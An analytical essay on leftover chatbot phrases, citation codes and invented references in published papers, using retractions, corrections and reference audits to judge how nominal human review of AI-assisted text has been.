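# What Leaked Chatbot Artifacts in Published Work Reveal About Nominal Human Oversight

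## What a leaked artifact shows about the people who reviewed the text

A leaked artifact is a trace in a finished document showing that somebody passed on a chatbot's output without checking that passage. Such traces have turned up in journal articles, court filings, judgments and official reports since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2024, for example, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a study comparing blended learning with traditional teaching, and its reference list contained the words "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. The editors' *Retraction* (2024), issued that April, says they could not verify 18 of the 76 works cited and that 6 more entries appeared to contain errors. The authors said the only AI tool they had used was Grammarly, to improve the language.

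Six people had put their names to that article, and it had gone through peer review, copyediting and typesetting. This is why artifacts are useful evidence about human oversight. Many AI systems come with an oversight claim, a statement that the system is safe or lawful because a human reviews what it does. The claim relies on a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. An outsider can usually see only that the person approved the output, but a leaked artifact gives some indication of how closely they checked it.

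A leaked line in a published paper suggests that nobody read that line attentively, because anyone who had would have deleted it. In October 2023 Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, reported the same two words at the end of a methods section in a paper on cleaning up contaminated soil. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who searches for such phrases, asked how they had survived "the coauthors, editors, referees, copy editors, and typesetters". Each of these is a review layer, a stage at which a person may catch a defect. The words would have been removed if anyone had caught them, so every layer they passed through missed them.

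A reader may notice odd wording without recognising it as a chatbot's. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, thinks this is likely with a conversational turn of phrase or a stray "I", but much less so with a sentence about the writer's last knowledge update. Text can also be added late. In a correction to a medical paper, quoted by Glynn, the researchers explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit "newly added content" and had overlooked the copied button label in their haste. If they added that passage during revision, the first-round referees never saw it.

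It is harder to say how far one bad line discredits the rest of a document. arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, takes a strict view. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that authors who leave incontrovertible evidence of unchecked chatbot output face a one-year ban. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, in Times Higher Education, gives his reason as "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a sensible rule for readers, who cannot tell which paragraphs the authors checked, but it does not establish that the whole paper went unchecked. The haste in the medical paper may have affected only one passage.

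### Where the artifacts come from

Chatbot phrases are remarks that a chatbot addresses to its user, such as "as an AI language model" or "certainly, here is". Developers train chatbots to warn people about the limits of their training data and, as Glynn puts it, to converse like a helpful customer service professional. Answers therefore often include remarks meant only for the user, and a person who pastes the whole answer pastes those remarks too. One of the more serious examples is an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment, which CERN Courier (2026) mentions among the leftovers that arXiv treats as grounds for suspension.

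Interface labels come from the chatbot's web page, not from the language model. "Regenerate response" was a button in early releases of ChatGPT, and anyone who selected too much of the page copied the label along with the text. The label is good evidence that someone copied the text by hand from a browser. It also dates the text, so a later fall in the number of papers containing it would be weak evidence that anyone had begun to read more carefully.

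Citation markup codes are a newer kind of leaked artifact. When a model answers from retrieved files or web pages, it marks each source with a short code. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for software developers, gives examples such as "turn0file1", in which the first number counts the model's calls to a search or retrieval tool and the second identifies the item. The developer's software must turn the code into a link or remove it before the user sees the answer. If that step fails, the raw code stays in the text. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports that editors have found "turn0search0" in articles since February 2025. In a thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Why is ChatGPT adding content references?*, users complained of similar strings at the end of their scripts. Someone may have read the answer carefully on a screen that showed the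 code as a link, but a leaked code suggests that nobody read the text carefully after pasting it.

Invented citations, which much of the literature calls hallucinated citations, are references to papers, books, court cases or quotations that do not exist. A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), a process that does not itself involve looking anything up. References have a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal, so the model can complete one fluently whether or not the work exists.

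Some untraceable references do not come from chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the works cited in 2.5 million papers and found that a small, steady share of references matched no record even before ChatGPT, mostly because of formatting quirks or sources that the databases do not index. They attribute only the later rise above that share to language models. Someone therefore has to confirm by hand that a particular cited work does not exist. If it doesn't, who or what invented it hardly matters for judging the review, since the same people let it through.

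### Nominal, partial and substantive review

Review is substantive when the reviewer checks the output and can change or stop it. It is nominal when a reviewer who has a duty to check signs off without checking. Much real review is best called partial, because the reviewer checks some things and not others.

An invented citation proves that nobody opened the source, since it doesn't exist, but not that nobody read the document. A referee can read every page of a paper and find a mistake in the statistics without checking the bibliography. This is probably common, given that Zhao and colleagues found most invented citations thinly scattered through papers that otherwise look legitimate. Somebody may even have done a quick search for the title and found a match. The same researchers found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, listed only because other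 papers cite them.

A chatbot phrase in the body of an article is evidence about whether anyone read the text, but not about whether anyone opened the sources. In the *PLOS ONE* case, the button label was in the reference list, so it was evidence about both. Glynn observes that if the authors had been slightly more careful in copying, the missing works might never have been noticed.

A document whose references all exist has not necessarily been checked. Wiki Education, an organisation that supports students who write Wikipedia articles for their courses, examined articles that a detection tool had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its account of what it learned in 2025, reports that only 7% of these articles had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because they cited a real, relevant-looking source for a statement it did not contain. A *PLOS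 One* *Editorial Note* (2026) describes the same defect in a journal article whose first four references exist but do not appear to support the sentences that cite them. The corresponding author replied that the references supplied methodological background, which did not satisfy the editors. A reviewer who confirmed only that each work existed would have passed all four. Checking for invented citations therefore catches the crudest failures, but much nominal or partial review leaves no artifact.

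### Who had a duty to check

To call a review nominal is to accuse someone, and the accusation makes sense only against a person who had a duty to check.

Lawyers have the clearest duty to check what they submit. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney to sign every filing. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* summarises the signature as certifying that the contents rest on "a reasonable inquiry". Under the rule's earlier wording, at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991), the signature explicitly certified that the signer had read the filing. It is hard to see how an inquiry into the law could be reasonable if the signer never opened a cited case.

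Researchers have a comparable duty under publishers' policy rather than law. Glynn documents a broad consensus among publishers that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility, which stays with the person who used it. arXiv's code of conduct, as Dietterich quotes it on FlowingData (2026), makes each author fully responsible for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". According to CERN Courier, arXiv normally holds all co-authors who agreed to be listed jointly responsible, so the duty extends to those who did not use the chatbot.

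Many authors now also attest to the check in writing. *Uncertainty aware resilience enhancement of energy hub integrated distribution networks*, a 2026 engineering paper in which nobody has alleged any defect, includes a typical declaration. Its authors state that they used ChatGPT for language editing, then "critically reviewed, verified, and edited the affected text as needed", and that they take full responsibility. The declaration shows that they accepted the duty to check the text. There is no reason to doubt their account, but careless authors could sign the same statement, and readers could not tell the difference.

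Preprint moderators check submissions only briefly. arXiv's page on its *Volunteer Moderators* describes "quick checks" of subject area and scholarly character; if a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. The research institute Data & Society likens the process to a single look, enough to see whether a paper engages with its field. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, states in its *Moderation Policy* that it does not carry out peer review and does not "thoroughly evaluate papers". Nobody has asked these moderators to audit reference lists. If an invented citation gets past one of them, any fault lies in how the moderation process was designed, and it would be wrong to call the moderator's work "nominal".

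Peer reviewers are harder to judge because they sign nothing like Rule 11, and editors mainly want their judgement on the methods and the argument. Cabanac still calls editors and reviewers the gatekeepers of science, and most readers probably assume something similar. It seems fair to treat missing a chatbot phrase and missing an invented citation as different failures. A reviewer who misses a chatbot phrase in the running text has not done the reading that anyone who accepts the job agrees to do. Missing an invented citation is better described as partial review, because nobody clearly assigned reviewers the task of checking citations, and opening every reference in a list of 76 would take days.

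### What the records contain

Most of the evidence comes from retraction notices, sanction orders and publisher investigations. None of them was designed to measure review.

A retraction notice documents the defect in a paper. In its 2019 guidelines, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, asked that a notice identify the article, state who is retracting it and give the reasons, but did not ask for an account of what the reviewers had checked. Its August 2025 revision added undisclosed AI involvement as a ground for retraction. Journals follow the guidelines unevenly. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complains that some notices report little more than the fact of retraction.

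Even a good retraction notice can describe the faults in a text precisely without explaining who reviewed it. In a *Retraction* (2026) of a paper on producing a bacterial toxin, the *PLOS One* editors gave the numbers of eight references they could not retrieve, three with apparent errors and eight that seemed irrelevant where they were cited. They did not say who had reviewed the paper or how. Their *Retraction* (2026) of an economics paper, issued the same month, mentions concerns about "the peer review process" but does not explain them. In the 2024 notice on the blended-learning study, the editors end by regretting that they had not identified the problems before publication. They concede a failure somewhere in the journal but do not say at which layer it occurred.

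Sanction orders, the written decisions in which courts penalise a lawyer or party, give more detail. Rule 11, in the text published by Justia, requires them to describe the conduct and explain the basis for the penalty. Before a federal court fines a lawyer on its own initiative, it must order the lawyer to show cause, which means explaining why the court should not impose a sanction. The resulting decisions often include the lawyer's account of who drafted the filing and who opened which cases. That account needs some discounting because the lawyer has a licence to protect. Orders also have little reason to examine the court's own checking, such as whether a clerk looked up the citations. Some cases never produce a fine, because a court cannot impose a monetary sanction on its own initiative if the parties settle or drop the claims before it issues the show-cause order.

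Publisher investigations can uncover patterns that no single notice would reveal, but the public usually sees only the result. In a case that did not involve chatbots, Hindawi, a journal publisher owned by Wiley, retracted a paper about English teaching. Its notice, *Retracted* (2023), reports "one or more" of six signs of manipulation, including meaningless content and rigged peer review, but does not specify which. Hindawi also said it had not investigated whether the authors knew. Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that it was investigating the soil paper Cabanac had questioned and could not share details. Glynn found that the eventual retraction did not mention AI and referred only to "nonstandard phrases".

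All of these cases are on record because somebody noticed a problem, which biases them in more than one direction. Light proofreading removes a chatbot phrase and leaves the invented facts in place, so the collected cases lean towards the most careless authors, and towards documents that attract hostile or expert readers, such as an opposing lawyer. The cases also exclude successful review, because an editor who deletes "regenerate response" before publication creates no public record. They can therefore establish that nominal review happens, and sometimes how, but they cannot be used to calculate the pass-through rate (the share of defects entering a review layer that are still there when the document leaves it) or its complement, the catch rate. To estimate either, a researcher needs a count of the defects that went in, or a seeded test, in which known defects are planted and the researcher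 counts how many the reviewers notice.

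## Chatbot phrases left in journal articles, and how publishers responded

Glynn's study is based on Academ-AI, a collection of academic documents with signs of undisclosed chatbot use. The first version of the analysis, from November 2024, covers 500 documents. The second, from November 2025, covers 768, from journals, conference proceedings and textbooks. The sign is usually a phrase, but the collection also includes an article in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* with AI-generated figures, including an anatomically impossible cross-section of a rat's genitals. The journal retracted that article three days after publishing it.

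Anyone can search for such phrases, but the number of hits depends heavily on the index. Google Scholar includes a lot of material from outside reputable journals, so its raw counts make those journals look worse than they are. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024) reports "perhaps less worrying" results from similar searches in Dimensions, a more selective index, limited to research articles published after November 2022. However, Dimensions lags behind publication and so misses the newest cases. Two Elsevier papers that the post discussed did not seem to be in it yet.

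In the November 2024 version, 13.8% of documents contained text that addressed the reader as "you". One paper on communication between vehicles included a request for more details so that "I can offer more specific insights". "Regenerate response" appeared in 58 documents (11.6%). Statements that the writer was an AI language model appeared in 8.6%, as did warnings that the writer had no access to some relevant data. These categories overlap because one sentence can fall into two or three of them. The percentages also depend on which phrases people searched for, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots produce each one.

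Some of these phrases are stronger evidence against reviewers than others, since a referee can mistake a conversational "you" or "I" for clumsy writing. Fewer than one document in ten contained the unmistakable "as an AI language model". For many of the others, the fairest criticism is that reviewers let strange writing through, which is less serious than ignoring an explicit statement that a machine wrote the text.

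About one in five of the 500 documents came from a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI text, and Glynn finds that the affected journals tend to charge higher fees and attract more citations than their peers. Predatory journals, which collect fees and do little or no reviewing, are therefore unlikely to explain the whole problem. Cabanac's early searches support this. By October 2023, according to Retraction Watch, he had flagged more than 30 papers containing "Regenerate response", not counting those in predatory journals, and had found nine with some version of "As an AI language model, I".

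Leaked phrases account for only a small part of the AI-assisted text in journals. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* describes an analysis that found signs of possible chatbot involvement in about 1% of articles published in 2023, based on the rising use of words such as "intricate" and "noteworthy". Such words don't show that review was careless, because an author can check every sentence a chatbot drafts and still keep its vocabulary. Academ-AI contains far fewer cases, but each of the clearer ones provides evidence about whether anyone read the text.

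### Four articles that their publishers withdrew

Glynn's first version records only six retractions among the 500 documents. Four of them deserve a closer look, though they show publishers at their most responsive.

A 2023 paper in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* offered new solutions to a nonlinear wave equation and contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. It appeared in the journal's ninth issue that year and was retracted in the tenth. The retraction notice identified ChatGPT as the tool involved. The label has no meaning in a mathematical argument, so anyone following the argument line by line should have noticed it. But it is weak evidence of what the authors used ChatGPT for, because it is as easy to copy with a paragraph ChatGPT polished as with one it invented.

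Other journals responded differently to the same two words. *Toxins*, which published the medical paper whose authors blamed their haste, issued a correction and let the article stand. Springer Nature retracted the soil paper, but only in 2024, and its notice did not mention AI. The editor-in-chief in that case already had reason to be watchful, because Cabanac and a fellow investigator, Alexander Magazinov, had written to him the year before about dozens of suspicious papers in the journal. He told Cabanac that he had taken action and that "this is not over".

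Cabanac also wondered whether the soil paper came from a paper mill, a business that sells author slots on papers, some of which contain fabricated data. If he was right, the people named as authors may never have worked on the text, and the journal's staff and referees may have been the first people who intended to check it.

The article in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, an Elsevier journal, was about a separator for lithium metal batteries and had five named authors. It included the line "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". This is more informative than a button label because it is a reply to a request. Somebody had apparently given a chatbot a topic and asked for an introduction, which goes well beyond correcting the English. Nearly every reader looks at the introduction, so even a referee who skipped the technical sections should have caught the line, as should any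 of the five authors on a final read-through. Elsevier published the retraction notice in the same volume as the article.

*Radiology Case Reports* published the most alarming of the four. Eight authors described how surgeons had treated injuries to a four-month-old girl's portal vein and hepatic artery. One sentence began by summing up the management of such injuries, then broke off into an apology that included the words "I don't have access to real-time information or patient-specific data", followed by a statement that the source was an AI language model. The sentence was ungrammatical as well as out of place, so even a copy editor with no medical knowledge or experience of chatbots had reason to query it.

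The wording also raises doubts about the content. It suggests that somebody asked a chatbot for a summary that depended on details of the case, which the chatbot did not have. This does not prove that the clinical facts elsewhere were wrong. But a case report is valuable almost entirely for its authors' first-hand knowledge of one patient, and here they passed on a summary without reading it.

The journal removed the article. In its notice, it described the use of generative AI as a breach of policy but not as the reason for the removal, so a count of articles withdrawn because of AI would omit this one. Removal is more drastic than retraction, which normally leaves the text available with a warning. Glynn therefore has to refer readers to screenshots of the original wording that Cabanac posted on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers.

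In the *PLOS ONE* case, the editors could have deleted "Regenerate response" from the reference list and published a correction. As Glynn points out, the phrase does no more scientific harm there than a misspelling. But the editors re-examined the whole bibliography, and that is how they learned of the missing works. The retraction followed within weeks of publication, so the check was evidently feasible, but nobody had done it beforehand.

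The authors' statement that they had used only Grammarly is hard to reconcile with the label of a ChatGPT button. Publishers often have to rely on such statements because an editor can see that a phrase is out of place but usually has no record of the session that produced it. Of the 11 formal notices in Glynn's first version, four named ChatGPT, the *PLOS ONE* notice included the authors' claim about Grammarly, and another included a claim of using Grammarly and Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool.

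### Most of the articles stayed as they were

As of November 2024, Glynn had found changes after publication in only 15 of the 500 documents (3.0%). Journals had retracted six, formally corrected five, and altered five without notice. One document is counted twice because it was altered without notice and later formally corrected. Formal action took a median of 104 days from publication. The median was 50 days for retractions and 120 for corrections, but with so few notices the difference could easily be due to chance.

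The 3.0% does not precisely measure how often publishers refuse to act, because some of the other 485 articles may have been too recent for a journal to have finished an investigation, and some editors may not have known that their journal was in the collection. Still, the proportion of corrected cases does not seem to have changed much with time. A year later, with 768 documents, Glynn still described them as an extremely small minority. R&D World reports a similarly low rate of retractions and corrections, 1.6%, among biomedical papers that researchers had flagged for invented references.

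Even the formal corrections were mostly incomplete. Glynn checked each one against the journal's or publisher's own rules on declaring AI use, and only the one in *Information Fusion* brought the article into compliance.

| Journal | What happened to the chatbot text | Where readers can find the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| *Toxins* | The journal deleted it | Only in the correction notice |
| *Resources Policy* | The journal put it in brackets | Only in the correction notice |
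| *Annals of Medicine and Surgery* | It is still there | Only in the correction notice |
| *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* | It is still there | Only in the notice, which wrongly states that the article's acknowledgements now include it |
| *Information Fusion* | The journal first revised the article silently, then added an editor's note | In the article, as policy requires |

The *European Journal of Mass Spectrometry* case is a small example of a correction that was itself only nominally reviewed. The journal's publisher, Sage, requires authors to declare writing help from ChatGPT. The notice cited that rule and announced an updated acknowledgements section, but Glynn found no declaration in the article, a mistake anyone could have discovered by opening it.

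Glynn's test is also lenient, because it concerns disclosure. An article can pass with one added sentence about ChatGPT even if nobody has gone back over the paragraphs the chatbot wrote. For judging whether the article is reliable, a fresh check of its content matters far more than the declaration, and the *PLOS ONE* retraction shows how much such a check can reveal.

### Corrections without a notice

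The five silent changes are part of a wider practice. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) defines a stealth correction as a change to a published article with no correction note or other sign of the change. The team, which includes Glynn and Cabanac, identified 131 affected articles, with problems of many kinds besides chatbot text. In Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* (2025), the researchers call on publishers to log every change publicly.

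Some of these changes may be well meant, since an editor might see a stray button label as a typo and delete it. But the label was the only visible reason to doubt the rest of the article. If *PLOS ONE* had quietly deleted the two words from its article's reference list, the 18 missing works would probably still be cited there. Silent deletions also remove cases from any later count, so fewer phrases are visible in journals today than got past reviewers.

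Two large publishers defended themselves in Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024). MDPI, which publishes *Toxins*, said it had revised its process and now announces non-scientific changes as a "minor correction". It rejected part of the criticism, arguing that removing an article from a special issue's web page does not affect the scientific record and needs no notice. That distinction seems reasonable, and the new label would cover deleting a stray phrase if editors use it.

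Elsevier's reply was less convincing. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice". But Glynn recorded a silent revision in *Information Fusion*, an Elsevier journal, before the editor's note appeared. By February 2026, more silent changes to the content of Elsevier articles had come to light, including replaced images. Elsevier may well have this policy, but its journals have not always followed it.

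### What the Retraction Watch tag covers

Retraction Watch also maintains a database of retractions, which held more than 64,000 entries by April 2026 (*Weekend reads*, 2026). The database tags each entry with the reasons for the retraction, and one of the available tags is for computer-aided or computer-generated content. Sokolov (2026) found this tag on 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 (*Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*).

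The figure is compatible with Glynn's because Glynn measured how many suspicious articles had been retracted, while Sokolov measured how many retractions involved computer-made content. Journals can ignore nearly every leaked phrase and still have a large share of their retractions carry the tag, if they learned of most of the tagged articles in some other way.

Many probably did. The tag's name is broad enough to cover software much older than ChatGPT, such as programs that assemble nonsense papers or reword copied text. It also applied to retractions from Hindawi's mass clean-up in 2023. Hindawi's notice for the English-teaching paper, for example, did not specify which faults that article had. A tag based on a notice like this records a suspicion about a batch of papers and cannot confirm that a chatbot wrote any particular one.

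Sokolov's main argument addresses part of this problem. Hindawi contributed nothing to the 2025 figure, so the tagged retractions are clearly not just left over from one publisher's scandal. But the 2025 cases may not be mostly chatbot cases. Another publisher could have retracted a large batch after finding a paper mill in its own journals, and retractions in 2025 can involve articles published years earlier, even before ChatGPT. A convincing test would take a sample of the tagged notices, exclude articles published before November 2022, and count how many of the rest describe a chatbot phrase, an invented citation or an author's admission.

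The tag could also miss genuine cases. Someone who classified the soil paper from its notice alone would have no reason to apply the tag. The 23.6% figure is better understood as the share of retractions in which somebody believed that software had produced or altered some of the content. Because the tag can wrongly include cases as well as miss them, the figure should not be treated as a minimum or a maximum for chatbot involvement.

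### When the chatbot was the wrong suspect

Suspicion of chatbot use can also be mistaken. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* appears alongside an account of a journal that had to correct one of its retractions. The mistake seems to have involved "tortured phrases", which are strange substitutes for standard technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Whoever handled the retraction apparently overlooked that paraphrasing software produced such phrases well before language models became widely available.

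Finding that a chatbot did not produce a paper's tortured phrases does not necessarily clear the paper. The phrases are still a sign that somebody disguised copied text, and a referee who lets one through has still missed something. Mistaking them for chatbot output also inflates the count of articles written with chatbots. "Regenerate response" is much safer evidence because it is the label of a button in ChatGPT. Odd vocabulary could come from a paraphrasing tool, a poor translation, or an author writing in a second language, so an accusation based on it alone can easily be unfair.

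### Whether enforcement would help

Glynn wants publishers to correct or retract every case they can detect, even when the phrase itself did little harm. Glynn argues that authors will learn they need not declare AI use if journals ignore obvious violations, but that enforcement would give even unscrupulous authors a reason to declare it, since a stray phrase could expose them. Glynn compares this with conflicts of interest, which medical research once tried to prohibit and now manages through disclosure, with serious consequences for authors who conceal them.

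Glynn largely concedes a weakness in the comparison. An author who fears exposure can declare the chatbot, but can also delete the telltale phrases in a few minutes, far less time than it takes to check everything the chatbot wrote. Stricter enforcement could therefore produce cleaner-looking papers with the same errors. The deterrent was weak anyway, since Glynn found in 2024 that about 97% of the articles in the collection had no visible consequence.

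A 2026 study by He and Bu, which Bradford discusses in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, concluded that journals' policies had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing. Glynn told Bradford that the findings do not justify detection software, and that publishers could instead retract clear cases faster. Glynn also wants journals to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure, because nobody can say exactly where it ends. The *Toxins* authors, for instance, described their own use of ChatGPT as English editing.

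## Invented citations in journals and preprints

Unlike a stray chatbot phrase, an invented citation looks like any other reference until somebody checks it. It can get into a paper even when the authors worked from real sources. In September 2025 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), the two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, which identify papers in a large medical database, into formatted references. They did not check the output before submitting. Most of the commentary's more than ten references matched nothing in public databases, and the journal retracted it in July 2026.

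Language models often assemble invented references from real parts. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), examines one that named three psychologists who had written together. Its title used words from the titles of their real papers, the journal was real, and the volume and page numbers were plausible. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, began correctly but led nowhere. A referee who knows the field may find a reference like this more convincing than an outsider would, because the names are familiar.

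### How many there are

Three teams published estimates in April and May 2026. The broadest, by Zhao and colleagues, covers three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science) and a random 10% of recent articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journals. The team looked up the titles of cited works in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, allowing small differences in wording. A language model then removed news articles and other non-academic sources, and repaired titles that software had extracted badly. The team searched Google Scholar for the remaining 1.54% of references. They did not count a title as invented if at least three Google Scholar records mentioned it, even when the search did not find the work itself.

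To exclude ordinary mismatches, the team counted only the rise since November 2022. By August 2025 the rise was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The team multiplied these rates by the number of references each month, extrapolated to December, and estimated 146,932 invented citations for 2025.

That total is less exact than it looks. The last four months are a projection. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August count, and the team must have scaled that part up from the 10% sample, which magnifies any error in it. The method also attributes the whole rise to chatbots, although more citations to obscure or very new works would look the same. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes a manual check that offers the best reassurance on that point. Eight students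 searched without AI tools for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In all four, the share they judged not to exist was consistent with the estimate.

Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare AI at Columbia University, told Fortune (2026) that he began a second audit after an AI tool added an invented source to his own work. His team's letter, published in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026, covers 2.5 million PubMed Central articles from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. When a reference had a DOI or a PubMed ID, the team's software compared it with the record for that identifier. If the two did not match, the software searched four databases for the title and classed the reference as invented only if none of them had it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the share of papers with invented references as 1 in 2,828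 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives the total as 4,406, almost certainly because two digits were swapped. The announcement from Topaz's school, Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, gives 4,046, as do CIDRAP and The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The software's precision is a more serious source of uncertainty. It was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it classed as invented were not. If that rate applies to the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told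 Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

For the third estimate, *Nature*'s journalists worked with Grounded AI, a company that offers reference-checking software to publishers. They sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly across the year and five large publishers. The software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. In 65, they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 cited real works, and the journalists could not determine whether the remaining 13 did. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate to more than 110,000 affected publications among the roughly 7 million published in 2025. This extrapolation is weak because five large publishers are not typical of the whole literature. But 65 is a good minimum for the sample, since the software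 also rated a few hundred publications that nobody checked by hand as having some risk.

| Audit | What counts as invented | Result for 2025 | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The rise in titles that match no record | 146,932 citations in four collections | Real titles with made-up authors or journals |
| Topaz and colleagues | A mismatched identifier and a title in none of four databases | 1 in 458 biomedical papers | References with no usable identifier |
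| Naddaf and Quill, with Grounded AI | A work that a journalist could not find | About 1 in 60 publications | Anything outside the 100 most suspicious |

The audits all show that invented references increased quickly, but their totals differ widely. Zhao's and Topaz's teams both examined PubMed Central, so their figures should be comparable. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team counted 51 invented references per 10,000 papers. Zhao's team found that 0.27% of references were invented, and the papers in its sample have about 51 references each. That implies nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times Topaz's figure.

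Most of the gap probably comes from the identifiers. Topaz's software could examine only the 97 million of about 126 million references that had them, and invented works are most likely to be among the rest. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report pointed out that publishers and PubMed Central often add identifiers themselves by matching each reference to a database. An invented work usually has no match, so it gets no identifier and the audit misses it. Topaz's total is therefore best treated as a minimum. His trend is more useful, because the software left out such references throughout.

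Both teams date the sharp rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that papers usually take from submission to publication, but this can't be the main reason, because preprints skip that wait and show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when chatbots gained search and research-assistant features, which fits the timing better. It also suggests that authors had begun to rely on chatbots to find sources, when many had previously used them only for wording.

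Invented references may have become less common since. Retraction Watch's weekly digest for 28 November 2026 led with the suggestion that they "may be a thing of the past". None of the three audits covers anything published after mid-February 2026, when the rate Topaz measured was still rising.

### What moderators and editors catch

arXiv gave Zhao's team 30,981 submissions that it had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, invented citations made up 2.2% of the references in rejected papers, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented citations got through.

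Auditing references is not the moderators' job, so that pass-through rate is not evidence that they were careless. Nor is it evidence that they caught the other 21.2%, because rejecting a paper for any reason also keeps out its invented citations. Automated screening also helps. According to the Zhao and colleagues supplement, it flags submissions with odd bibliographies, among other features, and passes them to a moderator.

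Journals are a better test because their editors and referees are supposed to read the paper. Zhao's team compared bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published. An estimated 85.3% of the invented citations remained in the published versions. Editors and referees may have caught fewer than the other 14.7%, since some authors will have found the mistake themselves or cut the passage for other reasons.

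Grounded AI's experience seems to contradict this. Its chief executive, Joe Shockman, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in publications. They take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion. If the figures are comparable, publishers would be catching about 90%, compared with the roughly 15% that Zhao's team found.

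The two figures measure different things. Zhao's team began with 9,245 preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, only 3,992 of them had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, and the 85.3% covers the 2,241 of these that the team could obtain from PubMed Central for comparison. It therefore leaves out any paper that an editor rejected after noticing an invented citation and that no other journal took.

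The two findings can both be true only if journals accept papers with invented citations far less often than other papers. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain one invented citation each, and accepts 400. For the rate among published papers to be a tenth of the rate among submissions, those 400 can contain only 4 invented citations when published. If 85% of the invented citations in accepted papers survive to publication, the journal can accept only about 5 of the 100 affected papers, while accepting 44% of the others.

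A few journals may well review references substantively. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match known ones, then checks those by hand. She says she was not doing this before 2025. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions that turn out to contain invented references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns such submissions to the author, and usually rejects those in which more than a small proportion of the references are invented.

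A 90% catch rate seems too high for journals in general. The ratio comes from pilot programmes, and publishers may have tried the software first on journals that already had a problem. Authors also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, so one paper with an invented citation can count as several submissions but at most one publication. Papers published in 2025 were mostly written before the ones now being submitted, at a time when invented citations were rarer. The software also flags many real references by mistake, so the ratio is based on suspected cases rather than confirmed ones.

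The bioRxiv data also suggest a lower catch rate. Even if journals had permanently rejected every preprint they had not yet published, about 37% of the invented citations would have reached print (43% of the preprints multiplied by 85%), for a catch rate of 63%. The true rate must be lower, because many of those preprints were probably still under review. This calculation is rough because the 9,245 preprints include older ones with ordinary bibliographic errors, which had more time to reach a journal, and because bioRxiv has the lowest rate of invented citations of the four collections, so its authors may not be typical.

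Journals most likely keep out many invented citations by rejecting whole papers and remove very few from the papers they accept. For readers of published work, the 85.3% is the more relevant number. Acceptance is some evidence that a paper is better than the average submission, but very little evidence that anyone looked up its references.

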